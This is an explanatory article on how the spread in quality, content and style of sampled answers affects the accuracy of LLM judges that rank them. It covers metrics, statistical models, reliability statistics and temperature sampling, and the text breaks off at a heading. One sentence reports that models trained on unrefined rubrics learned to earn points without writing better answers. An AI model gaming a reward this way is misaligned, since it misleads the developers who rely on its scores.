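# How the diversity of sampled answers affects a model judge's ability to rank them

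## Candidate pools, judges and what reliable ranking means

A large language model can write different answers to the same question because it picks each piece of text partly at random. Developers often sample several answers and have a language model rank them, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". The answers to one question form a candidate pool, the models that write them are generators, and the model that scores or ranks them is the judge. The quality of the ranking depends on both the judge and how much, and in what ways, the answers in the pool differ.

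Suppose a doctor asks what dose of the blood thinner apixaban to give an 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation who weighs 58 kg and has normal kidney function. US labelling halves the usual dose, from 5 mg to 2.5 mg twice a day, for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or more, weight 60 kg or less, and raised blood creatinine. This patient meets the first two, so the right answer is 2.5 mg. A developer samples four answers. Three recommend 5 mg because her kidneys work well, and one recommends 2.5 mg. The judge must rank the four without being told which is right.

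The developer could have drawn all four answers from one generator (a single-model pool) or taken one from each of four generators (a mixed pool). This choice may affect whether the developer can trust the ranking. Four answers from one model may all contain the same mistake, or differ so little that ordering them is guesswork. Answers from four models may differ more in the dose they give, but they also differ in length, layout and tone, and the judge may rank them on those features instead.

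Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) studied a real version of this case in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. For each of 620 questions from practising US physicians, they collected one answer from each of eight models. The same models then served as judges, each ranking all eight answers at once, unlabelled and in random order. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by 1.22 positions on average, so a mixed pool can introduce differences unrelated to medicine.

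### What the rankings are for

The most direct use of a judge's ranking is to pick an answer to show someone. In best-of-N selection, a developer samples N answers and keeps the one the judge ranks first, so the order of the rest doesn't matter. Better selection could often improve results. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had groups of model instances answer 2,450 medical questions and then vote or confer. Picking a correct initial answer whenever there was one would have beaten the groups' actual accuracy by 13 to 14 percentage points.

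Judges also prepare training data. They can label pairs of answers as preferred and rejected to teach another model what to favour, or they can select the best answers for it to imitate. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, used a judge to select from 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts, about four per prompt, generated by several models. They kept the judge's top answer to each prompt, then the highest-scoring 10, 25 or 50 per cent of those, and trained a small model on the result. Models trained on the judge's selections generally did better than models trained on random ones. A judge's mistakes have wider effects here than in best-of-N selection, because the trained model learns from them.

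In reinforcement learning, the judge supplies the reward. The model in training samples answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A judge trained to output such scores is called a reward model. Landesberg (2026) points out in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* that differences between scores for the same prompt drive learning, but reports no training runs that measure the effect. The judge can also score answers against a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. In the health and finance experiments of *Chasing the Tail* (2025), models trained on unrefined rubrics improved early and then declined quickly, a sign that they had learned to earn points without writing better answers.

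Finally, rankings are used to compare the models that generate the answers. Each model answers the same questions, and an evaluator averages its ranks. Random errors on single questions tend to cancel out in the average, but a judge's consistent preference for one model's style does not. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) gave model judges the same pairs of answers that clinical specialists had compared. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about which model was best but ordered the others differently.

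The application sometimes determines what kind of candidate pool the judge must rank. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces two test sets with six answers to each question. In one, the answers come from six models of clearly unequal ability, to represent model comparison. In the other, all six come from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to represent reinforcement learning and rejection sampling, in which a developer discards all but the best samples. In best-of-N selection and in building preference data, the developer can choose the kind of pool.

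### Three ways to ask for a judgment

Most work uses one of three formats, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists as pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging.

A pointwise judge sees one answer and returns a score. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for step-by-step reasoning and then a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Sorting the scores ranks the answers, except where scores tie, which is common. When Gondara and colleagues asked three judges to accept or reject each answer, two or more answers shared the top score in 77 to 78 per cent of prompts, and the winner had to be picked at random. A scale from 0 to 100 reduced that to 40 to 47 per cent. Many ties remained because the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, mostly multiples of five.

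A pairwise judge sees two answers and returns the better one, or a tie. Ranking four answers this way takes six comparisons. Direct comparison can detect differences that separate scores miss. Landesberg found that a GPT-5 judge tied 59.8 per cent of 7,000 pairs when it scored the answers separately, and 3.9 per cent of the same pairs when it compared them directly. However, the order of the answers can affect the result. Gondara and colleagues sometimes showed their judges two copies of one answer, so any preference could only reflect position. Two judges returned a tie at least 95.8 per cent of the time. The third, Nemotron-3-Nano, did so in 42.3 per cent of cases and otherwise tended to choose the copy shown first.

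A listwise judge sees the whole pool and returns an ordering, as in the study of physicians' questions. This takes fewer calls than comparing every pair. For 15 test instances from an engineering design task, *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025) needed one call to the judge instead of 105, and the ordering matched the reference about equally well (a correlation of 0.86, against 0.85 for pairwise comparison). In a simpler version, the judge picks only the best answer. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, showed judges five answers from five models and asked for the letter of the best.

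No format is the safest choice in every setting. Direct comparison did well in Landesberg's test on pairs, but did worse than scoring in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six open-weight models with expert panels on German hospital documents. Chance-corrected agreement with the experts was 0.62 to 0.87 when the models scored summaries and 0.20 to 0.50 when they compared discharge summaries in pairs. But the two tasks used different documents and criteria, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

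### Quality, content and style

Answers in a pool can differ in quality, content and style. The size of the differences in quality is the pool's quality spread, usually given as a standard deviation. Answers differ in content when they cite different facts, follow different methods or reach different conclusions. They differ in style when their length, formatting, tone or wording varies without making them better or worse.

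Differences in content and differences in quality vary separately. Two answers might both arrive at 2.5 mg, one by counting the criteria on the label and the other by citing the clinical trial behind them, and so differ in content but hardly in quality. Changing "5 mg" to "2.5 mg" in an otherwise identical answer barely alters the text but makes a wrong answer right. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes edits that should change a judge's verdict from edits that should not, and points out that an edit's size is no guide to which kind it is. Which edits should change the verdict also depends on the criterion. A change in tone matters when the judge is assessing tone, but not when it is assessing accuracy.

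Here are two pools of answers to the apixaban question, with the dose that each answer recommends:

| | Bulleted summary | Long paragraph | Table | Two-sentence reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 | 5 mg | 5 mg | 5 mg | 5 mg |
| Pool 2 | 5 mg | 5 mg | 5 mg | 2.5 mg |

The two pools look about equally varied to a reader skimming them or to a program that counts shared words. But only the second contains an answer with the right dose, so no judge, however good, can find one in the first. A judge can pick out the correct answer in the second pool if it doesn't penalize that answer for being short.

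### Measuring a ranking

Several measures compare a judge's ranking with the truth, or with the best available substitute, such as expert ratings. These measures can disagree sharply. An illustrative pool from Landesberg has four answers, here called A, B, C and D, with true quality scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the truly better answer higher; guessing gives 50 per cent. A judge that orders the pool B, A, C, D gets five of the six pairs right, or 83 per cent. When a judge can return ties, its accuracy depends on how they are counted. The GPT-5 judge in Landesberg's main experiment was right on 67.6 per cent of the pairs where both it and the reference ranked one answer higher, but its accuracy was 55.2 per cent when each unresolved tie counted as half right.

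Rank AUC applies when answers are either correct or incorrect. Ji and colleagues define it as the probability that the judge ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one from the same pool. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average. If A is the only correct answer, the order B, A, C, D scores two thirds, because A ranks above two of the three incorrect answers.

Recovery measures what the judge's choice is worth:

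recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − average quality) ÷ (quality of the best answer − average quality)

Over many prompts, each quantity in the formula is averaged across prompts before dividing. Recovery is 0 for random picking and 100 per cent for perfect picking. The average quality in this pool is 0.7425, so the judge that put B first has a recovery of about −27 per cent, despite getting 83 per cent of pairs right. A judge that orders the pool A, D, C, B gets only half the pairs right but has a recovery of 100 per cent, so it is the better judge for best-of-N selection.

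Within-prompt correlation is the correlation between judge scores and true quality after subtracting each prompt's average from both. Without that step, the correlation also reflects how well the judge detects that some prompts draw good answers from every model, which doesn't help it choose among answers to the same prompt. For example, across 5,000 prompts with four answers each, the GPT-5 judge had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 and a recovery of 21 per cent. Differences between prompts made up 81 per cent of the variance in the reference scores.

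The remaining measures can be computed without ground truth. Order-swap inconsistency is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two answers are swapped. It ranged from 17 to 34 per cent among the judges that Pakull and colleagues audited. Feng and colleagues also check whole rankings by counting the fewest verdicts that would have to change for a judge's pairwise preferences to form a coherent order. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, one verdict would have to change.

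Inter-judge agreement is how often different judges give the same verdicts on the same answers. Because judges sometimes agree by chance, researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Two judges that agree on 80 per cent of pairs, when chance alone would produce 50 per cent, have a kappa of 0.6. Even strong judges can differ widely. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 disagreed with one another when scoring the same medical responses against the same rubric. A single measurement of agreement can also be misleading. When Schroeder and Wood-Doughty repeated the same judgments 100 times with three judges, varying only the random seed, agreement between the judges ranged from 0.167 to 1.

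### A judge can be consistent and wrong

If a judge always prefers the longer answer, and the answers in the pool above run from longest to shortest as D, C, B, A, it will return that order every time. Swapping the order in which two answers are shown doesn't change its choice, so its order-swap inconsistency is zero, and another judge with the same preference would agree with it on every pair. Yet it gets all six pairs wrong, and its recovery is about −40 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

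Real judges show milder forms of this. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small judges each scored 300 answers three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3 per cent of the answers, but its scores correlated only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters, who agreed closely with each other. Qwen2.5-7B's scores correlated 0.340 with that average. The two judges' scores correlated 0.531 with each other, so their agreement overstated how well either matched the human ratings. All the answers came from one very small model, and larger judges may do better on stronger answers.

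Different consistency checks also catch different faults. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdicts, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but that one of the two positions won about 69 per cent of its comparisons. Swapping the order of the answers exposes this position bias, but would not expose a preference for length, because an answer is the same length in either position.

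Chen and colleagues asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and tested how edits affected the verdicts. The judges kept their verdict after about 94 per cent of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed it after only 32 per cent of the edits that should have changed it. The paper points out that a judge could be perfectly stable simply by giving the same verdict whatever the evidence.

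## Why ranking accuracy depends on the spread of quality

The same judge can rank one pool of answers well and another badly, because accuracy depends on how large the differences in quality are compared with the judge's scoring errors. A small error won't reverse the order of two answers if one is much better, but it often will if they are nearly equal. A simple model from the theory of mental testing makes this relationship exact.

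### Signal and error

The model treats each score as a sum:

observed score = true quality + judge error

An answer worth 7 points might receive 7.8, for example, which is an error of 0.8. Suppose the errors average zero and have nothing to do with quality. The variance of the scores (their standard deviation, or SD, squared) is then the variance of quality plus the variance of error. Reliability is the share that comes from quality:

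reliability = quality variance ÷ (quality variance + error variance)

Reliability runs from 0, when the scores are all error, to 1, when they contain no error. It equals the square of the correlation between scores and true quality. For answers to the same prompt, that correlation is the within-prompt correlation.

A formula for pairwise accuracy needs one more assumption, that quality and error both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Draw two answers at random and call the better one A. The judge ranks A first unless its errors favour the other answer by more than A's lead in quality. Now plot A's lead in quality on one axis and its advantage from error on the other, each in units of its own standard deviation. A's lead can't be negative, so the point lies somewhere in a half-circle of directions, and every direction is equally likely. The judge is right across the 90 degrees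 where its errors favour A. It is also right across a further slice, where the errors favour the other answer but not by enough to matter. The tangent of that slice's angle is quality SD ÷ error SD, so, with the angle in radians:

chance of ordering a pair correctly = 1/2 + arctan(quality SD ÷ error SD) ÷ π

A judge whose scores have an error standard deviation (SD) of 1 point would rank about 65 per cent of pairs correctly in a pool of answers with a quality SD of 0.5 points, and about 81 per cent in a pool with a quality SD of 1.5 points.

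Now suppose the answers also differ in style, which shifts the judge's scores with an SD of 1 point, regardless of quality. Variances of independent errors add, so the total error SD rises from 1 to √2, or about 1.41.

| Pool | Quality SD | Error SD | Reliability | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 65% |
| Wide | 1.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 81% |
| Wide, with style error | 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.53 | 76% |
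| Narrow, with style error | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.11 | 61% |

A developer who adds answers from other models to the narrow pool could end up in either of the last two rows. If the new answers widen the range of quality as well as style, accuracy rises from 65 to 76 per cent. If they differ only in style, it falls to 61 per cent. Accuracy depends only on the ratio of the quality SD to the error SD, so the quality SD would have to rise from 0.5 to about 0.71 to offset this much style error.

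Scoring each answer several times and averaging the scores reduces errors that vary from run to run, but not a consistent reaction to style. If all of the judge's original error varies in this way, unlimited repetition removes it and leaves only the style error, which has an SD of 1. Accuracy then returns to 81 per cent in the wide pool and 65 per cent in the narrow one.

### Thurstone's and Bradley and Terry's models

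The formula above averages over all the pairs in a pool, but psychologists had earlier modelled the comparison of two particular items. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone proposed that an observer comparing two items, such as specimens of handwriting, reacts to each through a "discriminal process" that can vary between occasions. The observer picks whichever specimen seems better on that occasion. Thurstone wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* that the law relates the distance between two items to the probability of telling them apart correctly on a single occasion.

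*Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives the modern form, in which μ is an item's average perceived quality, σ is the SD of the perceptions, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x:

P(i beats j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) ÷ √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

If a judge's scoring error on each answer has an SD of 1 point, the judge correctly orders two answers half a point apart 64 per cent of the time, and two answers 2 points apart 92 per cent. Averaging these probabilities over all the gaps between answers in a normally distributed pool gives the arctangent formula.

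The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one, which has a similar shape:

P(i beats j) = e^sᵢ ÷ (e^sᵢ + e^sⱼ)

Here, s is an item's score. Two items with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Developers commonly train reward models by fitting this formula to pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

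When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare answers directly, the model's accuracy rose steadily with the gap in reference quality between the two answers, from 66.3 per cent for small gaps to 94.1 per cent for large ones.

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) adapts Bradley–Terry to model judges by multiplying the gap in scores by a number for each judge, called its discrimination. A judge with high discrimination consistently prefers the higher-scoring item even when the gap is small, and one with discrimination near zero chooses almost at random. If all the items are equally good, discrimination can't be estimated from any amount of data, so the comparisons can't show which of two judges is better. Discrimination also measures only how closely a judge follows the ranking that the framework infers from all the judges, so judges with a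 shared bias could all appear to have high discrimination.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) adds a fixed chance, α, that the judge ignores the answers and picks one of the two at random. The better answer's chance of winning therefore cannot exceed 1 − α/2, however large the gap in quality. If α were 0.2, the limit would be 90 per cent.

### Where the assumptions can fail

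Quality is often not normally distributed. For example, an answer about apixaban recommends either the right dose or a wrong one, so a pool might contain one right answer and three wrong ones. The percentages in the table would change for such a pool, but larger gaps in quality would still be easier to detect.

The size of the error may also vary between answers. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C. The gap in quality between B and C is 50 per cent larger than the gap between A and B, but observers notice both gaps 71 per cent of the time because their perceptions of C vary more. Judges can also respond less to the same difference when the question is hard. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems. The average scores of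 correct and incorrect solutions were much closer together on problems that the judge itself could rarely solve.

Errors can also be correlated with quality. If the style shifts in the wide pool have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, perhaps because the better generators also write in a style the judge scores higher, accuracy is about 81 per cent, as high as with no style error. With a correlation of −0.5, it is about 71 per cent. Several answers can also share the same error. If a judge adds a point to everything one model writes, the ranking doesn't change in a pool of only that model's answers, because they all get the extra point. In a mixed pool, the point raises that model's answers relative to the rest.

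When the aim is to rank the generators themselves, it also matters whether the judge treats them differently. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) use "constancy" to mean the assumption that a judge makes the same pattern of errors for every model it scores. If constancy holds and the judge scores answers only as right or wrong, enough data will reveal the true order of the models, as long as the judge marks good answers wrong less often than bad ones. With three or more score levels, even unlimited data may not determine the order.

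Suppose a judge gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 to 20, 60 and 20 per cent of model X's answers, and to 35, 25 and 40 per cent of model Y's. If the judge makes no errors, Y is ahead, with an average of 2.05 against 2.00. But if the judge gives a 2 to 40 per cent of the answers that deserve a 1, and makes no other errors, X is ahead, with a true average of 1.87 against 1.82. The scores are consistent with both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence about the judge. Vossler and colleagues note that such reversals are a danger mainly for models that are close together. When the score distributions are extremely different, the order may hold under any plausible pattern of errors.

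### Range restriction

When the answers in a pool are closer in quality, reliability and correlation fall even if the judge's errors stay the same. This effect is called range restriction, and in the worked example it lowers reliability from 0.69 to 0.20. It also makes an entrance exam look like a poor predictor of grades at a selective university, where nearly every student did well on the exam.

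Landesberg's data show the effect of widening the spread of quality. They include a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, which the main analysis leaves out. Putting these answers back raised the GPT-5 judge's overall correlation with the reference scores from 0.47 to 0.82, and its recovery from 21 to 67 per cent. Leaving out ties, the judge was right on 98.2 per cent of the pairs that set an unhelpful answer against an ordinary one, but it was no better than before at telling ordinary answers apart. The higher figures are accurate for pools that contain such bad answers, but would mislead a developer whose pools contain only competent ones.

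*Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), which tests models on Japan's national school assessment, provides a less clear-cut case. Across models, GPT-4o's marks for open-ended answers correlated with human raters' marks at 0.90 in science and 0.60 in mathematics, but at about zero in Japanese, where the human raters put the models' accuracy close to 25 per cent. Range restriction is one likely reason. But there were only four open-ended Japanese questions, and GPT-4o gave some models zero, which also distorted the comparison.

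### What a reliability figure describes

Range restriction is a particular problem for reliability statistics that require no correct labels. Zhu (2026) examined three of these statistics in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, using 210 artificial answers to 15 science questions. Each answer contained a random selection from its question's checklist of ten statements, often with similar but different statements in place of the missing ones, so the correct verdict on every item was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each statement was present. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers and was wrong on 4.72 per cent of items.

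The best known of the three statistics is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20. It is high when answers that satisfy one checklist item tend to satisfy the others too:

KR-20 = K ÷ (K − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total scores)

The coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore have scored almost the same, so the coefficient does not measure the judge's reliability. The data come from one judge using one prompt, so comparisons between judges or prompts cannot be used to isolate the judge's own contribution.

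The close match was partly luck. Random errors at the judge's measured rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. Haiku's errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which made the items look more consistent and raised the figure.

Zhu then simulated sets of answers with different spreads while holding the judge's error rate at 4.72 per cent. The average KR-20 was 0.01 when every answer had the same chance of containing each statement, and 0.68 when that chance ranged from 10 to 90 per cent across answers. A wider spread could also offset the effect of a higher error rate on KR-20, which was 0.451 with a judge that erred on 10 per cent of items and 0.457 with one that erred on 20 per cent but scored a more varied set.

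The other two statistics are the dependability index, a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which estimates how well pass-or-fail decisions would match those from a much larger set of checklist items. Neither measures the share of decisions that are correct, though both are easily mistaken for it. With a pass mark of five items, Haiku's decisions were correct for 92.8 per cent of the answers, but its dependability index was 0.60 and its Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.81. The correct verdicts themselves scored 0.54 and 0.78, so even a judge that made no mistakes would not reach 1 on either statistic.

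Zhu recommends reporting any reliability figure together with:

- the number of checklist items, answers and questions, the standard deviation of the correct total scores, and the average correlation between items;
- the value of the same statistic on the correct verdicts;
- a clear label for the dependability index, if it appears, and no comparison of it with accuracy;
- how often the judge accepts missing items and rejects present ones, overall and for each checklist line, with margins of error that group answers to the same question.

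Only the error rates describe the judge directly. Haiku accepted 10.4 per cent of missing items and rejected 0.1 per cent of present ones, and five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. A team could use these figures to rewrite the worst lines. A team with correct labels for only some answers can report the error rates and the comparison with correct verdicts on that subset. Without any labels, it can reword the judge's instructions and measure how much the scores change. Repeating the same prompt is not a substitute, because in an earlier pilot with 20 answers the judge gave identical scores twice, which would count as perfect reliability even if the scores were wrong.

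In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) varied the judge's prompt, which does provide information about the judge, but they took a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to judge. Zhu objects that this reliability also depends on how much the scored samples differ in quality, so the same judge would fall below a fixed threshold on one set of samples and above it on another.

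The experiment is small, tests only one judge, and uses artificial answers that repeat the checklist statements word for word, which probably makes judging easier than usual. Counting all the unusable outputs as errors would raise the error rate from 4.72 to 18.3 per cent. But the main argument would hold for any judge, because it follows from how the statistics are defined.

### Differences between questions don't help a ranking

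Answers can vary widely in quality across questions but differ little within each question, which gives a judge little basis for ranking them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per answer, on a scale from 1 to 10. Differences between questions made up 55.3 per cent of the variance in scores, and variation between repeated scores of the same answer made up 44.7 per cent. Yagubyan interprets the differences between questions as genuine differences in quality.

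Differences between questions can't help a judge choose between two answers to the same question, so an overall correlation can overstate how well the judge ranks those answers. The quality variance in the signal-and-error model has to be the variance within a pool, which the 55.3 per cent figure doesn't estimate.

The gap between the two answers to each question is more informative. It averaged 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, while repeated scores of one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60. By Thurstone's formula, a judge that scores each answer once has a 59 per cent chance of ranking them in the same order as its long-run average scores when the gap is 0.19, and a 66 per cent chance when it is 0.36. Its chance of picking the better answer could be lower, because the standard deviation doesn't include errors that the judge makes every time.

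Yagubyan made the test hard by deliberately choosing pairs of good answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The judges also compared each pair directly 50 times, and on average 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the most common one. The median was only 4 per cent for one judge and 6 per cent for the other, but eight of the 29 questions exceeded 20 per cent for each judge. The order of the answers changed between runs, so some of these reversals may come from position bias. A majority vote over 11 runs was enough, on average, to match the 50-run verdict 95 per cent of the time, but for the least stable questions even 50 runs were too few.

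### How coarse scores turn small gaps into ties

Rounding further reduces ranking accuracy when quality gaps are small. Suppose a judge's underlying assessments of two answers are 8.1 and 8.3, but it must return whole numbers, so both get an 8. A gap of 0.2 points crosses a rounding boundary about one time in five, so four in five such pairs tie. Even if the judge's underlying order is always right, breaking the ties at random gives an accuracy of 60 per cent. Answers whose assessments differ by a point or more never tie, so rounding doesn't reduce accuracy for them.

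Judges make this worse by using only part of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models score preferred and rejected answers to 5,000 prompts. Some judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8 out of 10. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the answer that GPT-4 preferred higher in 50.1 per cent of pairs and gave both answers the same score in 42.5 per cent. InternLM2.5 20B gave tied scores in 69 per cent.

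A ten-point scale reduced Llama's ties to 27.1 per cent. Its strict agreement with GPT-4 rose by 11.1 percentage points and its outright disagreement by 4.3, so most of the ties it broke matched GPT-4's preference. Finer scales have limits, though. Choi and colleagues found that a five-point scale modestly improved reliability for several criteria, but a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain and sometimes reduced reliability. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge could choose any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it tied 66.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 16.1 per cent for the reference scores.

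In Landesberg's test on pairs, GPT-5 settled most such ties correctly when it compared the two answers directly. It had tied 3,662 pairs in which the reference preferred one answer. In direct comparison, it chose an answer in 97.9 per cent of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5 per cent.

Girrbach and colleagues recover some of the lost detail without comparing answers directly. They average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, instead of using the single score it writes. If the judge gives 8 a probability of 60 per cent and 9 a probability of 40 per cent, the result is 8.4. If the split is 75 to 25, the result is 8.25, although the judge would most often write 8 in both cases. This method improved average accuracy on pairs by up to 5 percentage points over ordinary ten-point scores with ties broken at random. It failed for Prometheus, a model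 trained specifically as a judge, which did not follow the required prompt.

Averaging repeated scores can also break ties, because an answer that scores 8 on some runs and 9 on others averages between the two. This may explain why bunched scores did little visible harm in the experiment by Son and colleagues, who scored each solution 64 times. Their two Qwen3 judges gave many solutions scores near 10, while the two GPT-OSS judges used most of the ten-point scale. Yet rank AUC was only slightly lower for the Qwen3 judges (0.66 and 0.69) than for the GPT-OSS judges (0.69 and 0.71).

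## How temperature and other sampling settings change the spread of answers

A developer who samples every answer from one generator can still change how much the answers differ. The main control is temperature, which sets how often the generator picks a token other than the most likely one. Raising it can widen the spread in quality that a judge relies on, partly by making some answers worse.

### Temperature, top-p and min-p

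A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ (sum of e^(zⱼ ÷ T) over all tokens j)

Here, z is a token's logit and T is the temperature. With only three possible tokens, whose logits are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

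| Temperature | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Temperature doesn't change which tokens are more likely than others. As it approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 1, so a temperature of 0 means always choosing that token, which is called greedy decoding.

Most of the many thousands of tokens in a model's vocabulary make no sense in any given sentence, and a high temperature raises their combined probability. Truncation methods exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) describes the common methods. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches p. Min-p keeps every token at least p times as probable as the most likely one.

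Suppose the software applies truncation after temperature. At a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.9 excludes the third token in the table, because the first two have a combined probability of 0.91. A min-p of 0.2 also excludes it, because its probability of 0.09 is less than a fifth of the most likely token's 0.67. At a temperature of 2, both settings keep all three tokens. Truncation therefore limits the effect of a high temperature but doesn't cancel it.

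### When a different token makes a different answer

Choosing a different token often changes only the wording, but sometimes it changes the answer. In an example from Troshin and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B works out what a football player spent on her kit, including ¥30 cleats on sale for two-thirds of the price. The model correctly calculates that two-thirds of 30 is 20, then begins a sentence about what the cleats cost. The next token is "20" with probability 0.68 and "30" with probability 0.32. If the model writes 20, it reaches the correct total of 115, but if it writes 30, it goes on to subtract 20, prices the cleats at 10, and reaches 105.

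If those are the probabilities at a temperature of 1 and no other token is possible, the model has an 18 per cent chance of writing 30 at a temperature of 0.5 and a 41 per cent chance at a temperature of 2.

Raising the temperature can make answers vary more in wording or content. It can also make some of them go off topic or turn into nonsense.

Average accuracy can stay almost the same over the lower part of the temperature range. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compares four open-weight models at temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions about little-known facts. The share of questions on which a model recalled all the required information changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. Individual answers may still have improved or worsened, since gains on some questions could offset losses on others.

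Raising the temperature can also increase variety and failures together. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), models answered survey questions as members of different demographic groups. At low temperatures, their answers to several questions collapsed onto a single option. Higher temperatures spread the answers out and brought them closer to those of real populations, but markedly increased the number of invalid responses.

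### Why failures make ranking look easier

In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B respond to 500 creative prompts, such as story openings and requests for unusual uses of an object. The model answered each prompt once at each of three temperatures (0.3, 0.8 and 1.5), and two judges ranked the three responses by creativity. GPT-4o ranked the response generated at 1.5 last on 499 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on all 500.

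The rankings for the other two temperatures, 0.3 and 0.8, were much closer. Counting ties, GPT-4o ranked the response from 0.8 first on 293 prompts and the one from 0.3 first on 217. For Gemini, the counts were 321 and 248. Three human raters also ranked the responses to 150 of the prompts without knowing the temperatures. They put 1.5 last almost every time, and each rater's average ranks for 0.3 and 0.8 differed by at most 0.05.

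The human raters co-wrote the paper, and both they and the models were told to penalize incoherence. But the failures would have been hard to miss anyway, because at a temperature of 1.5, 88 per cent of the sampled tokens were outside the 200 most likely. At 0.8, only 0.09 per cent were outside the 100 most likely.

The two judges' rankings had an average correlation of 0.79, and the human raters' had an average of 0.77. Failures account for nearly all of this agreement. Two raters who always put the same response last and order the other two by tossing a coin would have an average correlation of 0.75, because their rankings have a correlation of 1 when the tosses match and 0.5 when they don't.

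Failed answers can improve a judge's results without improving the answer it picks. Suppose a generator's four answers are worth 8, 7, 7 and 6 points, and the judge can't tell them apart. It gets half the pairs right, its recovery is zero, and its pick is worth 7 points on average. At a higher temperature, one of the 7-point answers becomes gibberish worth 1 point. The judge recognizes the gibberish but still orders the other three at random. It now gets 75% of the pairs right and its recovery rises above zero, but its pick is still worth 7 points on average.

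The quality SD has risen from 0.7 to 2.7 points. The judge now gets 75 per cent of pairs right, because it always ranks the three pairs with the gibberish correctly. The average quality has fallen to 5.5, so the judge's recovery is (7 − 5.5) ÷ (8 − 5.5), or 60 per cent. Yet its pick is still worth 7 points on average, and the best answer is still worth 8. If the 8-point answer had turned into gibberish instead, both the judge's average pick and the best answer would have been worth less. The deliberately unhelpful answers in Landesberg's data raised the GPT-5 judge's recovery in the same way.

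### One temperature or several

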